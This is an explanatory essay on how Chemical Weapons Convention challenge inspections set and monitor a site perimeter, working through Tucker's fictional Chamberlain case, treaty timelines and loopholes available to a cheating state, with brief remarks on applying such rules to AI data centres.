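# Securing the perimeter and monitoring exits in chemical weapons challenge inspections, and how it could work at AI facilities

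## What is a challenge inspection, and why does it need a perimeter?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in 1993, took effect on 29 April 1997, and now has 193 member states. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection, in which international inspectors visit a site in that country at short notice to settle the suspicion. The site may be a chemical plant, an army depot, or a command bunker whose existence is secret.

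Inspectors cannot arrive unannounced, so the suspected state may have known for days which site they want to see by the time they get inside, and a truck can leave with evidence in minutes. The Convention therefore sets rules for a perimeter around the site, including where it runs, who records the vehicles that cross it, and what inspectors may do along it while they wait. Governments that agreed to limit AI would have the same problem at data centres, where the evidence may be much easier to move than a drum of nerve agent.

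### What the Convention bans, and who checks

In Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (the OPCW's official text), members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do these things. The promise applies "under any circumstances". According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, those words rule out using chemical weapons even in response to a chemical attack, and the ban covers civil wars and domestic conflicts, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 left open.

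Under the treaty, a toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The drafters made the definition this broad so that the ban would cover agents nobody had yet invented. The breadth also makes the inspectors' job harder, because finding a chemical often proves little unless they learn how much of it there is and what it is for. Order books, production logs and empty munition casings can matter as much as the chemical itself, and most of this evidence could be driven off the site in a van.

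The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply. All members sit in its Conference. An Executive Council of 41 of them supervises the work between sessions, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors. Most inspections are routine visits to check whether members have truthfully declared their weapons, their former weapons plants and the civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals.

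A state that wanted to cheat would presumably do so at a site it had not declared. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls the challenge inspection a "safety net" for this case. It can take place at any site, declared or not, and it begins with a specific accusation by a state. The Secretariat cannot start one itself. In October 2025, the Director-General reminded the Council that only member states can start an investigation (OPCW, 2025).

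### From the request to the report

Tucker's book contains the proceedings of a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed an invented case that makes the sequence easier to follow. In it, the United States suspects an undeclared industrial complex of about 700 acres in a fictional republic. Its evidence is a second-hand tip from an American doctor, an intercepted telephone call about a feedstock shortage, and infrared images of unusual work at night.

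The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request has to give the country, the point of entry (the airport or other place where the team will arrive), the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It also names an observer, whom the requesting state may send along if the inspected state agrees. The requesting state can provide the exact location later, as long as the Director-General has it in time to give the inspected state its notice. This helps keep the location secret, since 41 governments see the request as soon as it arrives and one of them may be friendly with the inspected state and could warn it.

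The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. If the Convention instead required a majority in favour, an accused state would need far fewer allies to block an inspection. In the workshop's case, the request reaches The Hague at 7.45 on a Monday morning, the Council meets at one o'clock, and the opponents don't get enough votes to stop the inspection.

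Meanwhile the Secretariat assembles a team, which cannot include nationals of either state concerned. The Director-General must name the site to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. Any delay after that notice gives the state more warning, and a shortage of flights could cause one. The workshop's planners wanted 30 inspectors on site but found only two airlines flying there daily, each with ten free seats per flight.

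At the point of entry the team presents its mandate, and most of the later deadlines are counted from this moment. In the perimeter phase that follows, the inspected state and the team settle where the line around the site runs, the state takes the team to it, and the team starts watching the exits while the two sides negotiate what happens inside. At an undeclared site, the state may take up to 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country to let the inspectors in.

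The inspection proper may last up to 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more. Tucker notes that the 84 hours include nights, so the team has three and a half days for a site that may have hundreds of rooms. The team sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning home. Within 20 days of the inspection's end, the inspected state sees a draft of the final report and can ask the Secretariat not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version is due within 30 days of the inspection's end.

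The final report contains the facts the team found and its judgement of how much access and cooperation it received, so any obstruction goes on record. The Executive Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to an inspection. If so, the Council may consider making that state pay some of the cost. Tucker thought inspectors were more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies than a "smoking gun" such as filled shells, which is another reason to guard papers and equipment.

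### From "anytime, anywhere" to a phased approach

Negotiators at first had in mind inspections that could be requested "anytime, anywhere" and that the receiving state could not refuse, even at nuclear missile assembly plants and military command centres. Cooper (1990), technical adviser to the British delegation, described this stage of the talks in *Inspections on Request*. Governments wanted a good chance of catching a violator, but they also wanted to keep foreign inspectors from learning about non-chemical weapons.

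Their solution was managed access, in which the inspected state and the inspection team negotiate how much the inspectors see of each place, so that the state can protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. The final treaty allows the state to remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. In exceptional cases, the state may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. In return, it must allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspicion. Partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway may be enough.

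One item on the list, random selective access, came out of British practice inspections. Cooper recalls that inspectors who had to fight for entry "inch by inch" grew more suspicious, particularly when the building turned out to be empty. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts instead let the team pick any 20% of the bunkers to inspect. This gave the inspectors control over where they looked without revealing the whole inventory.

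Cooper thought the free choice also showed that none of the bunkers held chemical weapons, since the hosts could not have predicted it. That seems too strong. If a single bunker had held them, a random 20% sample would have had an 80% chance of missing it. Sampling works better against a large stock. If five of twenty bunkers held weapons, four random picks would have about a 72% chance of hitting at least one, which would deter a cautious cheat.

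Before the inspectors in the same story went into the bunkers they had chosen, the hosts asked for time to cover some features of the nuclear weapons inside. The inspectors waited, and everyone who went in or out was checked to make sure that nobody removed anything. These checks made it acceptable to delay the inspection while the hosts protected their secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, applies the same principle to a whole site. Article IX still allows inspections of any facility or location, with no right of refusal, but negotiators gave up much of the demand for inspections at any time. Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the detailed procedures in stages: notice, arrival, agreement on a perimeter, a period of waiting outside it, and negotiated entry. An honest state can use the hours this takes to lock away papers and brief its staff.

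### What the line is for

A dishonest state can use the same hours to remove evidence. The minimum notice is 12 hours, and up to 108 more may pass between the inspectors' arrival and their entry to the site. The state could therefore have five days in which it knows which site will be inspected and no inspectors are inside. It could truck out munitions or production equipment, or move documents that would have revealed the rest.

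The perimeter is meant to make those five days less useful. It defines what counts as leaving the site, so the inspected state can be required to record the vehicles that leave. It also gives inspectors a place close enough to watch the gates before they have the right to enter. The perimeter protects the inspected state too, because it limits the area the team can ask to access.

In the Convention, "securing the site" means only monitoring its exits. The site is not sealed, and its ordinary business continues. The duty to record exits begins some time after notice is given, so anything that leaves in the first hours may go unrecorded.

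An AI facility, meaning a data centre that trains or runs large AI models, would have different things inside its perimeter than a chemical plant. Its most valuable machines are accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for AI calculations. Several accelerators sit in a server, a computer that one or two people can usually lift, and servers slot into racks, which are metal cabinets a little taller than a person. Fast cables join the racks so that thousands of accelerators can work on one model. Storage drives hold the training data and the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model on suitable hardware elsewhere. Fibre-optic links connect the building to the outside world. Evidence could therefore leave in a vehicle, in somebody's pocket or over a fibre-optic link, and the Convention's exit rules deal mainly with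 vehicles. Managed access would also be harder to apply, because a chemical plant can log off its computers to protect its secrets, but inspectors at an AI facility would be there to inspect the computers.

### No state has ever requested one

Nobody has yet used these rules in a real challenge inspection. In July 2025 the Director-General confirmed in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested one since the Convention took effect. No request has been reported since, as of early December 2026.

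States have often accused each other of violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. In March 2026 the UK government referred to Russia's "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and to reports of chemical weapon use in Sudan in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In November 2026 Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat* that Washington believes Iran has a chemical weapons programme and that Chinese research may be connected to one.

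Members have preferred other kinds of mission over challenge inspections. The OPCW lists operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom, which it ran on an "ad hoc and interim basis". Some of these, like the technical help for Ukraine's own inquiries, support a government that wants the facts established, so no one has to monitor the exits to stop the host from removing evidence.

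Tucker says states avoid requesting challenge inspections because of political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request. The perimeter problem probably also deters them. If the accused state has days to clean up, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accuser will have used its intelligence only to give its opponent a clean report.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have taken the risk and requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. The legal argument is serious, but an inspection of a suspected storage or production site would still have given the Syrian government days of warning.

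Participants at the 2002 workshop worried that the right to request a challenge inspection would lose credibility if nobody used it, and nobody has used it in the 24 years since. The Secretariat still trains for these inspections. In December 2024, 16 people attended a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. But as of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had still not designated a point of entry, which the Convention requires them to do. Most of the time limits for an inspection start at the point of entry.

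The OPCW is now short of money as well. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

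## How is the line around the site agreed?

Up to three versions of the line can exist in one inspection. The requesting state draws the requested perimeter. If the inspected state cannot accept it, that state proposes an alternative perimeter, which must enclose all of the requested one. The inspected state and the inspection team then negotiate the final perimeter, and if they cannot agree, the inspected state's proposal becomes final. Most of this procedure is in paragraphs 7 to 22 of Part X, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The requesting state takes no part in the negotiation, though its observer may advise the inspectors, so it helps if that state draws a good line the first time.

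### Drawing the requested perimeter

Under paragraph 7, the requesting state must identify the site as specifically as it can. It provides a site diagram tied to a reference point, with coordinates "specified to the nearest second if possible". If it can, it adds a general map and a precise diagram of the perimeter it wants. One second of latitude is about 31 metres, so rounding to the nearest second can shift the reference point, and the whole outline with it, about 15 metres north or south.

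Paragraph 8 sets three rules for drawing the line. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building or other structure. It must not cut through an existing security enclosure, such as a fenced compound. If the requesting state wants to include such an enclosure, the line must also run at least 10 metres outside it.

The 10-metre gap protects the inspected state's ability to negotiate access to buildings. According to the U.S. government's analysis, that state must give inspectors access within the requested perimeter, but it can negotiate over each building inside and may keep them out of some. The gap lets inspectors be within the perimeter without entering a building. If the requesting state could draw the perimeter along a single building's outer walls, access within the perimeter would mean access to the building, leaving nothing to negotiate.

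A requesting state can still single out part of a large site. If one fence surrounds the whole site, the requested perimeter may run inside the fence but may not cross it. Tucker notes that even when a site consists of areas that don't touch, the requesting state must draw one continuous line, which will also enclose the ground between them.

If the requesting state breaks the drawing rules, the inspection team redraws the line under paragraph 9. This will probably happen fairly often, since the requesting state may work from satellite images and may never have seen the site from the ground. The map may also be unclear. Tucker's workshop participants pointed out that a faxed map shows much less detail than the ground does, so the two sides may not know which side of a road the line is meant to follow. They treated settling such questions as "clarifying" the perimeter, not proposing a new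 one.

The 12-hour notice identifies the site but may not show the exact line around it. In the workshop's fictional case, the American notification gave the name and coordinates of the suspected chemical complex, the Chamberlain Facility, but included no map or diagram. The host government received the requested perimeter an hour after the inspectors landed, when they handed over their mandate.

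### The inspected state's answer

The inspected state has 24 hours from the team's arrival at the point of entry to accept the requested perimeter or propose another. If it accepts, the requested perimeter becomes final and the state takes the team there.

A US Commerce Department bulletin on OPCW inspections, updated in 2006, describes the host's side of this step for American companies. Government officials would ask the facility about its boundaries and whether it needed a different line, for example because the requested one ran into a structure or a natural obstacle. They would also consider who or what was just outside, because the inspectors may work in a band up to 50 metres wide beyond the final perimeter.

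The state has to get the team to the line by hour 36, even if it has not accepted the requested perimeter. It may start the journey at hour 12, before it has given its answer, which leaves up to 24 hours for travel to a remote site. The U.S. government reads this as also giving the inspectors a guaranteed 12 hours at the point of entry to rest and check their equipment, but they cannot watch the site's gates during that time. The state can send a few of them ahead but does not have to.

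Paragraph 17 governs the alternative perimeter. The inspected state must follow the same drawing rules as the requesting state and must include the whole of the requested perimeter, so it cannot exclude a suspicious building by redrawing the line. The new line should normally stay close to any security barrier around the site. It should also "bear a close relationship" to the requested perimeter, and the inspected state should try to achieve this by meeting at least two of three tests:

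- The alternative does not cover a significantly greater area than the requested perimeter.
- It runs a short, uniform distance from the requested perimeter.
- At least part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

None of these tests sets a numerical limit. According to the U.S. government's analysis, the negotiators avoided fixed limits to preserve flexibility and expected the two lines to be close together in almost all cases. A state that meets two of the tests has met its obligation under paragraph 17.

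In the same analysis, the United States goes much further and concludes that the inspected state can ultimately draw the alternative perimeter wherever it likes, provided it encloses the requested one. Its reason is that the duty to enclose the requested perimeter is worded with "shall", while the rules on closeness use "should". Other governments might well object to a line several kilometres out, but they would have to rely on the recommendations in paragraph 17, because the only firm geometric limit is on how small the area can be.

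### Testing a line 100 metres further out

Suppose the requested perimeter is a square with sides of 1 km, so it is 4.0 km long and encloses 100 hectares. The inspected state proposes a line 100 metres further out on every side. The new perimeter is 4.8 km long and encloses 144 hectares, which gives the inspectors 20% more line to watch and 44% more ground to search.

This alternative would probably satisfy paragraph 17. The two lines are a short and nearly uniform distance apart (up to 141 metres at the corners). On open ground, the inspectors could see the requested perimeter from the new one, and they need to see only part of it. Whether 44% more area is "significantly greater" is debatable, but the state doesn't need to meet that test because it has already met two others.

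The percentages understate how much the extra 100 metres affect what inspectors can observe. An inspector on the requested perimeter could be 10 metres from a building's wall, but would be 110 metres from the same wall on the alternative perimeter.

Moving the perimeter out by the same distance spreads the search much more thinly on a smaller site. If the requested perimeter were a 200-metre square, moving it out by 100 metres would increase the area from 4 to 16 hectares and double the length of the line. The new perimeter could still pass the tests on distance and visibility, so paragraph 17 protects a search of a small site rather poorly.

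A state might want to extend the line on one side only, to keep inspectors away from a particular building. If it moved one side of the 1 km square out by 500 metres, the area would be 150 hectares and the line 5.0 km long, not very different from the first example. But this would be harder to justify than moving the whole line, because the distance would not be the same on every side, so the state would have to rely on the visibility test and defend a 50% increase in area.

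### When the two sides disagree

If the team rejects the alternative, the two sides negotiate at the point of entry until hour 24. The inspected state may wait until hour 24 to make its proposal, and the U.S. government notes that this may leave no time for talks there. The state then takes the team to the state's proposed line, again by hour 36, and must give the team prompt access to that line so the two sides can continue negotiating there.

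The two sides then have up to 72 hours from the team's arrival at the location to agree. If the journey took until hour 36, the talks can last until hour 108. If they still disagree at that point, paragraph 21 makes the alternative perimeter final.

Hour 108 is also the deadline, under paragraph 39, for the state to give inspectors access within the requested perimeter. A state that uses every available hour must therefore open the site when the line becomes final. If the team reaches the line earlier, the talks end earlier but the deadline for access doesn't change. If the team arrived there at hour 20, for example, the alternative perimeter would become final at hour 92, and inspectors might still wait 16 hours to go in.

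The default favours the inspected state, which can get the line it wants by refusing to compromise, but it cannot use that line to reduce the area it has to open. Paragraph 38 requires access within the requested perimeter and, if the two differ, within the final perimeter as well. In the example of the 1 km square, the state would have to give access to the original 100 hectares and to the 44-hectare ring around them. The ring has no separate deadline, but inspectors have to cross it to reach the requested area, so the state must let them through in time to meet the deadline for that area.

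Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, points out in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that inspectors can count on getting inside the requested perimeter, but managed access still governs what they see there. Disagreements over the perimeter may therefore matter less than later ones over access to the buildings.

The team also needs to confirm it is at the right place, since the inspected state provides the transport and chooses the route. Paragraph 22 gives inspectors the right to use approved location-finding equipment and to compare their surroundings with landmarks on a map, and it requires the state to help them. The equipment list for the Chamberlain case includes a rugged GPS receiver, five compasses and five pairs of binoculars.

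### Faster rules for declared facilities

Much of this bargaining is unnecessary if the state has already declared the facility to the OPCW. The declaration includes the facility's outer boundary, and under paragraph 15 that perimeter becomes final if the requested perimeter matches or lies inside it. The inspected state may agree to shrink it to the requested line. If the requested perimeter is significantly larger than the declared one, the ordinary rules on accepting or replacing a requested perimeter apply.

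The state must bring the team to a declared perimeter by hour 24. For most declared facilities, paragraph 43 then allows at most three hours for a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan, so the inspectors go in by hour 27. That is 39 hours after the state is notified, if it gets only the minimum notice. At a declared facility for developing chemical weapons, the state has 12 hours to negotiate access, which moves the latest entry to hour 36. These facilities receive no routine inspections, so nobody has agreed in advance which areas inspectors can see.

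The U.S. government explains the short deadlines by comparing them with routine inspections. In a routine inspection, a chemical weapons storage facility has 51 hours, including the notice period, before inspectors enter. Plants that make chemicals on the treaty's third list face lighter inspection rules and get 123 hours. If the 108-hour limit applied to every challenge inspection, an accused storage facility would get more than twice as much warning as it would for a routine inspection.

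The faster rules exclude the many chemical plants that states declare only because the plants make ordinary organic chemicals in bulk. At many other industrial sites, the rules cover the declared plant but not the rest of the site, so a state that hid weapons work in the building next door would get the longer timetable there.

### The clock in the Chamberlain case

The Chamberlain Facility was undeclared, so the slower rules applied. The host government received notice at 4 a.m. on 2 July, and the first inspectors landed at 5 p.m., forty minutes late. Only four came because the flights were full, but host officials confirmed 5 p.m. as the official time of arrival, so the deadlines for the whole inspection started while 26 inspectors and all the equipment were still in Europe.

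At 9 a.m. the next day (hour 16), the host proposed a larger perimeter. The requested line ran between the facility fence and the railway, highway and river around it. The alternative followed the outer edge of the railway bed, the south side of the highway and the western shore of the river. The four inspectors faxed the proposal to The Hague, and an hour later the Secretariat told them to accept it with one change, moving the line to the river's eastern shore.

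The inspectors wanted to leave at once, but their hosts made them wait until the rest of the team had landed and officials had examined the equipment, which took until 9 p.m. The hosts agreed to the change at the river only then. This was hour 28, four hours after the Convention's deadline for talks at the point of entry, although this does not count as a violation in the scenario. The site was 150 miles away, and the buses reached the area at 2 a.m. on 4 July, hour 33.

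The hosts put the inspectors in a boy scout camp about a mile from the facility. They briefed the team from 3 a.m. to 5 a.m. and then announced that inspection inside the perimeter would begin 108 hours after the first inspectors had landed. The gates opened at 5 a.m. on 7 July. By then, the team had spent 75 hours near a perimeter that both sides had agreed on before the inspectors left the airport.

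The table compares this timetable with the Convention's limits, in hours from arrival at the point of entry. The column for declared facilities assumes that the declared perimeter applies and that the three-hour briefing rule governs entry.

| Step | Undeclared site | Declared facility | Chamberlain case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State receives notice of the site | 12 hours before or earlier | 12 hours before or earlier | 13 hours before |
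| State accepts the line or proposes another | By 24 | Not needed | 16 |
| Team reaches the line | By 36 | By 24 | 33 |
| Line becomes final | By 108 | Already declared | 28 |
| Inspectors enter | By 108 | By 27 | 108 |
| 84-hour inspection ends | By 192 | By 111 | 192 |

### Why a state might enlarge the line, and why a team might accept

An honest state may want a larger perimeter to keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings, such as a secret military laboratory just inside its fence. While they wait outside, inspectors can take samples and use instruments near the line.

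Another honest reason is property law. The U.S. government wants freedom in drawing the line because inspectors working next to it may raise constitutional questions about searches on private land, and it suggests putting part or all of the line on public property. The host's line in the Chamberlain case similarly follows the railway and the highway, which puts much of the inspectors' working band on public rights of way, except in two small towns.

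A dishonest state may want a larger perimeter in order to "dilute" the area under inspection, as Tucker's participants put it. A larger perimeter contains more places to hide things taken from the suspect buildings. Once the inspectors take over monitoring the exits, they stand outside the alternative perimeter, so a truck carrying drums from a suspect building to a shed in the added area would not pass them.

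A larger perimeter also leaves inspectors less time for each hectare. To cover the whole site in 84 hours, working day and night, a team would have to search about 1.2 hectares an hour for a site of 100 hectares, 1.7 for 144 hectares, and 3.4 for Chamberlain's 700 acres (about 283 hectares). Nobody would search a site this evenly, and a team that knew which building to look at might hardly notice the extra land. The extra land matters most when the accusation is vague, as in the Chamberlain case, where the informant had said only that one of the plants in a complex of about 50 structures was making gas.

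The participants thought the team would have to weigh these drawbacks against the delay from further negotiations. A line along a road or riverbank may also have the advantage of being easier to watch than one through woodland. The state exposes more of its territory too, since the Chamberlain inspectors' mandate let them work anywhere within the final perimeter, including parts outside the requested one.

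That mandate allowed the team to accept an alternative or negotiate a compromise if four conditions were met: (1) the requested perimeter broke the drawing rules, (2) the alternative satisfied paragraph 17 without hindering the inspection, (3) the changes made the exits substantially easier to monitor, and (4) the changes did not materially reduce the team's ability to inspect with the resources it had. Because the conditions are joined by "and", a literal reading would forbid the team to accept any replacement for a correctly drawn line, which can hardly have been the intention. The Secretariat approved the host's line within an hour, and it is unclear from the scenario whether it checked the conditions.

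The Secretariat may not have gained anything by accepting so quickly. Under Part X, a team that rejects the alternative perimeter still reaches it by hour 36 and enters by hour 108. Accepting may win goodwill and an earlier departure from the airport, but neither is guaranteed. In the Chamberlain case, the Secretariat conceded almost everything at hour 17, but the hosts kept the team at the airport for another 11 hours and then delayed its entry until the last hour the Convention permits. The inspectors might have done better to agree only in exchange for earlier entry.

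### Is 108 hours a right or a limit?

Whether the hosts were entitled to wait that long is disputed. Paragraph 39 requires access "as soon as possible", and no later than 108 hours after the team arrives. The workshop's summary describes the period as both a right and a guideline. It adds that the U.S. Department of Defense considers the 108 hours an absolute right, and that this view is controversial.

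The Pentagon's position has practical arguments behind it. A government may need days to find out who owns the site, get a decent map and secure secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In the United States, officials also need a separate criminal warrant for each owner who refuses to let inspectors in. A fixed period allows a government to plan for all this without having to justify every hour it takes to a foreign inspector.

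The words "as soon as possible" would have no effect if every state could take the full 108 hours regardless of circumstances. The Chamberlain hosts had agreed the perimeter by hour 28 and finished their briefing by hour 36, and they gave no reason for needing three more days. On the ordinary meaning of the text, they should have either explained what they still had to do or let the inspectors in.

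The stricter reading seems right but would be difficult to enforce, because Part X contains no procedure for making a state let inspectors in at hour 60. The inspectors can complain to OPCW headquarters, but the Executive Council will judge the delay only after the inspection is over. Anyone planning an inspection of an undeclared site should assume that a reluctant host will take all 108 hours.

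The five days of warning may do less harm than they seem to. Asada quotes an arms control expert who argued, and others agreed, that chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up and that modern instruments can find traces in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. Asada concludes that detection then depends on whether the inspectors can get to the vessel. This is reassuring about production equipment that stays where it was, but less so about sealed munitions or a box of production records, which a state could move in far less than five days and which might leave no chemical trace.

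## What must the inspected state record before inspectors arrive?

Until the inspectors reach the site, only the inspected state is required to monitor the exits, a duty known as self-monitoring. Paragraph 23 of Part X requires the state to start collecting "factual information" on every vehicle leaving the requested perimeter no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive at the point of entry. The state must give them this record when they reach the alternative or final perimeter, whichever comes first.

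### What goes into the record

The duty to record traffic covers land, air and water vehicles at all exit points, so a complete record would include trains, helicopters and boats as well as trucks. It also includes staff cars, although inspectors aren't allowed to search those later. It doesn't cover people on foot or anything going in, and the state doesn't have to find out what a vehicle is carrying. According to the U.S. government's analysis, this avoids a conflict with the Fourth Amendment of the U.S. Constitution, which restricts searches, because the state only has to monitor the traffic, not stop or search it.

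Paragraph 24, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the state choose among traffic logs, photographs, video recordings and data from chemical detection equipment that the inspectors provide, so a guard keeping a written log at each gate is enough. The paragraph sets no minimum content for a log entry, so "White truck, 03.10" would arguably comply, even without a number plate, a driver's name or a destination.

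The inspected state may have to look beyond the gates to find every exit. The Chamberlain Facility in Tucker's workshop has three road gates and a rail gate, but a boat could also leave by the river that runs along one side. If the requested perimeter covers only part of a fenced site, it may cross open ground and internal roads that have no gates. The Chamberlain hosts learned the exact perimeter only from the inspectors' mandate, which left them 11 hours to find the exits and put someone at each.

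### A day with no record

The state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the site and can wait until 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it starts recording. If it waits that long, it has an unmonitored period of at least 24 hours in which it knows the site without having to record anything. At an undeclared site, the inspectors may not reach the perimeter until 36 hours after they arrive in the country, so the state may then keep the record alone for another 24 hours. The timeline shows this slowest case, with the minimum notice.

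```
Hour   -12              0               12                              36
        |---------------|---------------|-------------------------------|---->
        State told      Team lands      State must                      Inspectors
        which site      at point of     begin its                       take over
                        entry           record                          the exits
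        [ no record required: 24 hours ][ state keeps record: 24 hours ]
```

At a declared facility, the inspectors must reach the perimeter by hour 24. This halves the time during which only the state keeps the record, but it doesn't shorten the unmonitored period.

Trucks carrying 20 tonnes each and leaving once an hour would remove 480 tonnes in 24 hours. In the Chamberlain case the period was slightly longer, because the hosts had 13 hours' notice and no record was due until 5 a.m. on 3 July. The production areas normally closed at 7 p.m., so the last ten hours fell at night, when few workers would have been there to see trucks being loaded.

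The actual warning was probably even longer. Tucker's participants expected word of a request to leak from the Executive Council, and a violator would already know which site to clean up. The Council's members received the Chamberlain request about two days before the hosts had to start recording vehicles.

The U.S. government's analysis describes a duty to monitor "as soon as practicable", particularly at sites the state may not control, such as private chemical plants. Officials may need several hours to reach a remote plant and work out where its exits are. Delay is harder to justify at a military base, which already has guards on its gates.

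The state also does not have to keep anything on the site in the meantime. Under Department of the Navy (2018) instructions, American ships and aircraft will not normally have to stay past their scheduled departure just for a challenge inspection. A ship could leave a naval base during the unmonitored period without appearing in any record the Convention requires. If it sailed at hour 15, the log would record its departure, but the ship would be at sea when the inspectors arrived.

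### Two lines and two sets of watchers

The inspected state monitors the requested perimeter itself, but the inspectors take over at the alternative or final perimeter, which may be further out. The table shows who must record a vehicle crossing each perimeter if the inspected state proposes a larger one and uses all the time allowed.

| Hours from arrival at point of entry | Vehicle leaves requested perimeter | Vehicle leaves alternative perimeter |
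|---|---|---|
| −12 to 12 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 12 to 36 | Inspected state | Nobody |
| After 36 | Nobody | Inspectors |

Suppose that at hour 5, before self-monitoring begins, the state moves some drums from a suspect building to a shed between the requested and alternative perimeters. Nobody has to record this. At hour 20 a truck collects the drums and drives out across the alternative perimeter. The state can leave the truck out of its record because the truck hasn't crossed the requested perimeter since self-monitoring began. When the inspectors arrive at hour 36, the shed is empty and the record is accurate. A state that can't remove everything before self-monitoring begins can therefore use the area between the perimeters to gain up to 24 more hours.

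The record is also harder to interpret when the lines differ, because a truck that left the requested perimeter at hour 20 may be in another city or parked behind a barn 100 metres away.

The state could close most of this gap by recording traffic at both lines. Where a single road crosses both, it would need only one more camera. Paragraph 23 doesn't require this, but the inspectors could ask for it in return for accepting a larger perimeter. However, the state may wait until hour 24 to propose that perimeter, when its 24-hour watch is already half over.

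### Who stands at the gate

The Convention lets each state decide who does the recording. For commercial sites in the United States, the Commerce Department's bulletin on OPCW inspections assigns the job to the federal government's Host Team, the officials who escort the inspectors. They may use logs, photographs or video. The State Department chooses when to tell the company about the inspection. If it waited until federal officials were outside the gates, a company cheating without the government's knowledge might have no unmonitored period, though this would not help if the government were involved in the cheating.

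For military sites, the U.S. Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Treaties Involving Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018) requires a team of treaty specialists to deploy to the base within 12 hours of the notice. Those assigned to self-monitoring begin by drafting a Self-Monitoring Plan. With the minimum notice, the specialists might not set off until the inspectors land, leaving 12 hours to travel, write the plan and put it into effect. According to a 2019 supplement for Europe and Africa, specialists based in the United States would face significant delays in getting there, so the regional command keeps its own trained people.

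The specialists only advise, and the base's own staff direct and carry out the preparations. This makes sense under a tight deadline, since the staff know the gates and the traffic. But people from the accused base would then probably write the log.

### Letting inspectors keep the record

Under paragraph 24, the state can also meet its obligation by letting one or more inspectors go ahead of the rest of the team and keep the record independently. The more sensible reading is that someone must still cover every exit, as paragraph 23 requires. Read literally, though, paragraph 24 would allow a state to admit one inspector to a site with four gates and record nothing itself.

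The Chamberlain inspectors had instructions to negotiate for an advance party as soon as they landed. The first four inspectors met their hosts at 6 p.m., and the site was five hours away by road, so some of them could have been at the gates by 11 p.m. This would have cut the unmonitored period from 25 hours to 19 and replaced the state's own record entirely. The advance party could also have looked over the ground and helped their colleagues negotiate the perimeter. The hosts instead kept the inspectors at the airport, as the Convention allows.

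Four inspectors might have been too few in any case. Tucker's participants recommended an advance team of one person per entrance plus one more, which would be five at Chamberlain. But only two of its gates needed watching around the clock, so even two inspectors would have covered most of the traffic for a while.

Article IX obliges the inspected state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, and the U.S. government points out that letting inspectors in early strengthens the state's case that it did so. A state that refuses may have an innocent reason, such as a shortage of escorts. Still, an honest state loses little by letting inspectors in early, because they would be outside the perimeter and would arrive there within a day or so anyway.

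### Can anyone believe the state's own record?

Tucker reports that the OPCW considered self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". The workshop's discussions were not for attribution, and the proceedings don't explain how the organisation reached this view. It probably did so because the inspected state keeps the record, chooses its form and has sole possession of it for up to 24 hours.

A guard can easily falsify a handwritten log by leaving out a line. Video is harder to falsify, but perhaps not by enough to matter. In 2002 the OPCW kept digital cameras off its list of approved equipment because it thought electronic images were too easy to manipulate. Almost all gate cameras are now digital, so by that standard, footage that a suspected state had recorded alone would deserve little trust.

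In the U.S. government's view, a state that uses the chemical equipment has less scope for false claims about removing chemicals. This applies only to vehicles the state checks with the equipment, and a detector would probably find nothing on a sealed shell or a box of papers. The equipment may also arrive too late. In the Chamberlain case, the team's equipment landed 23 hours after the first inspectors and 11 hours after self-monitoring had to begin.

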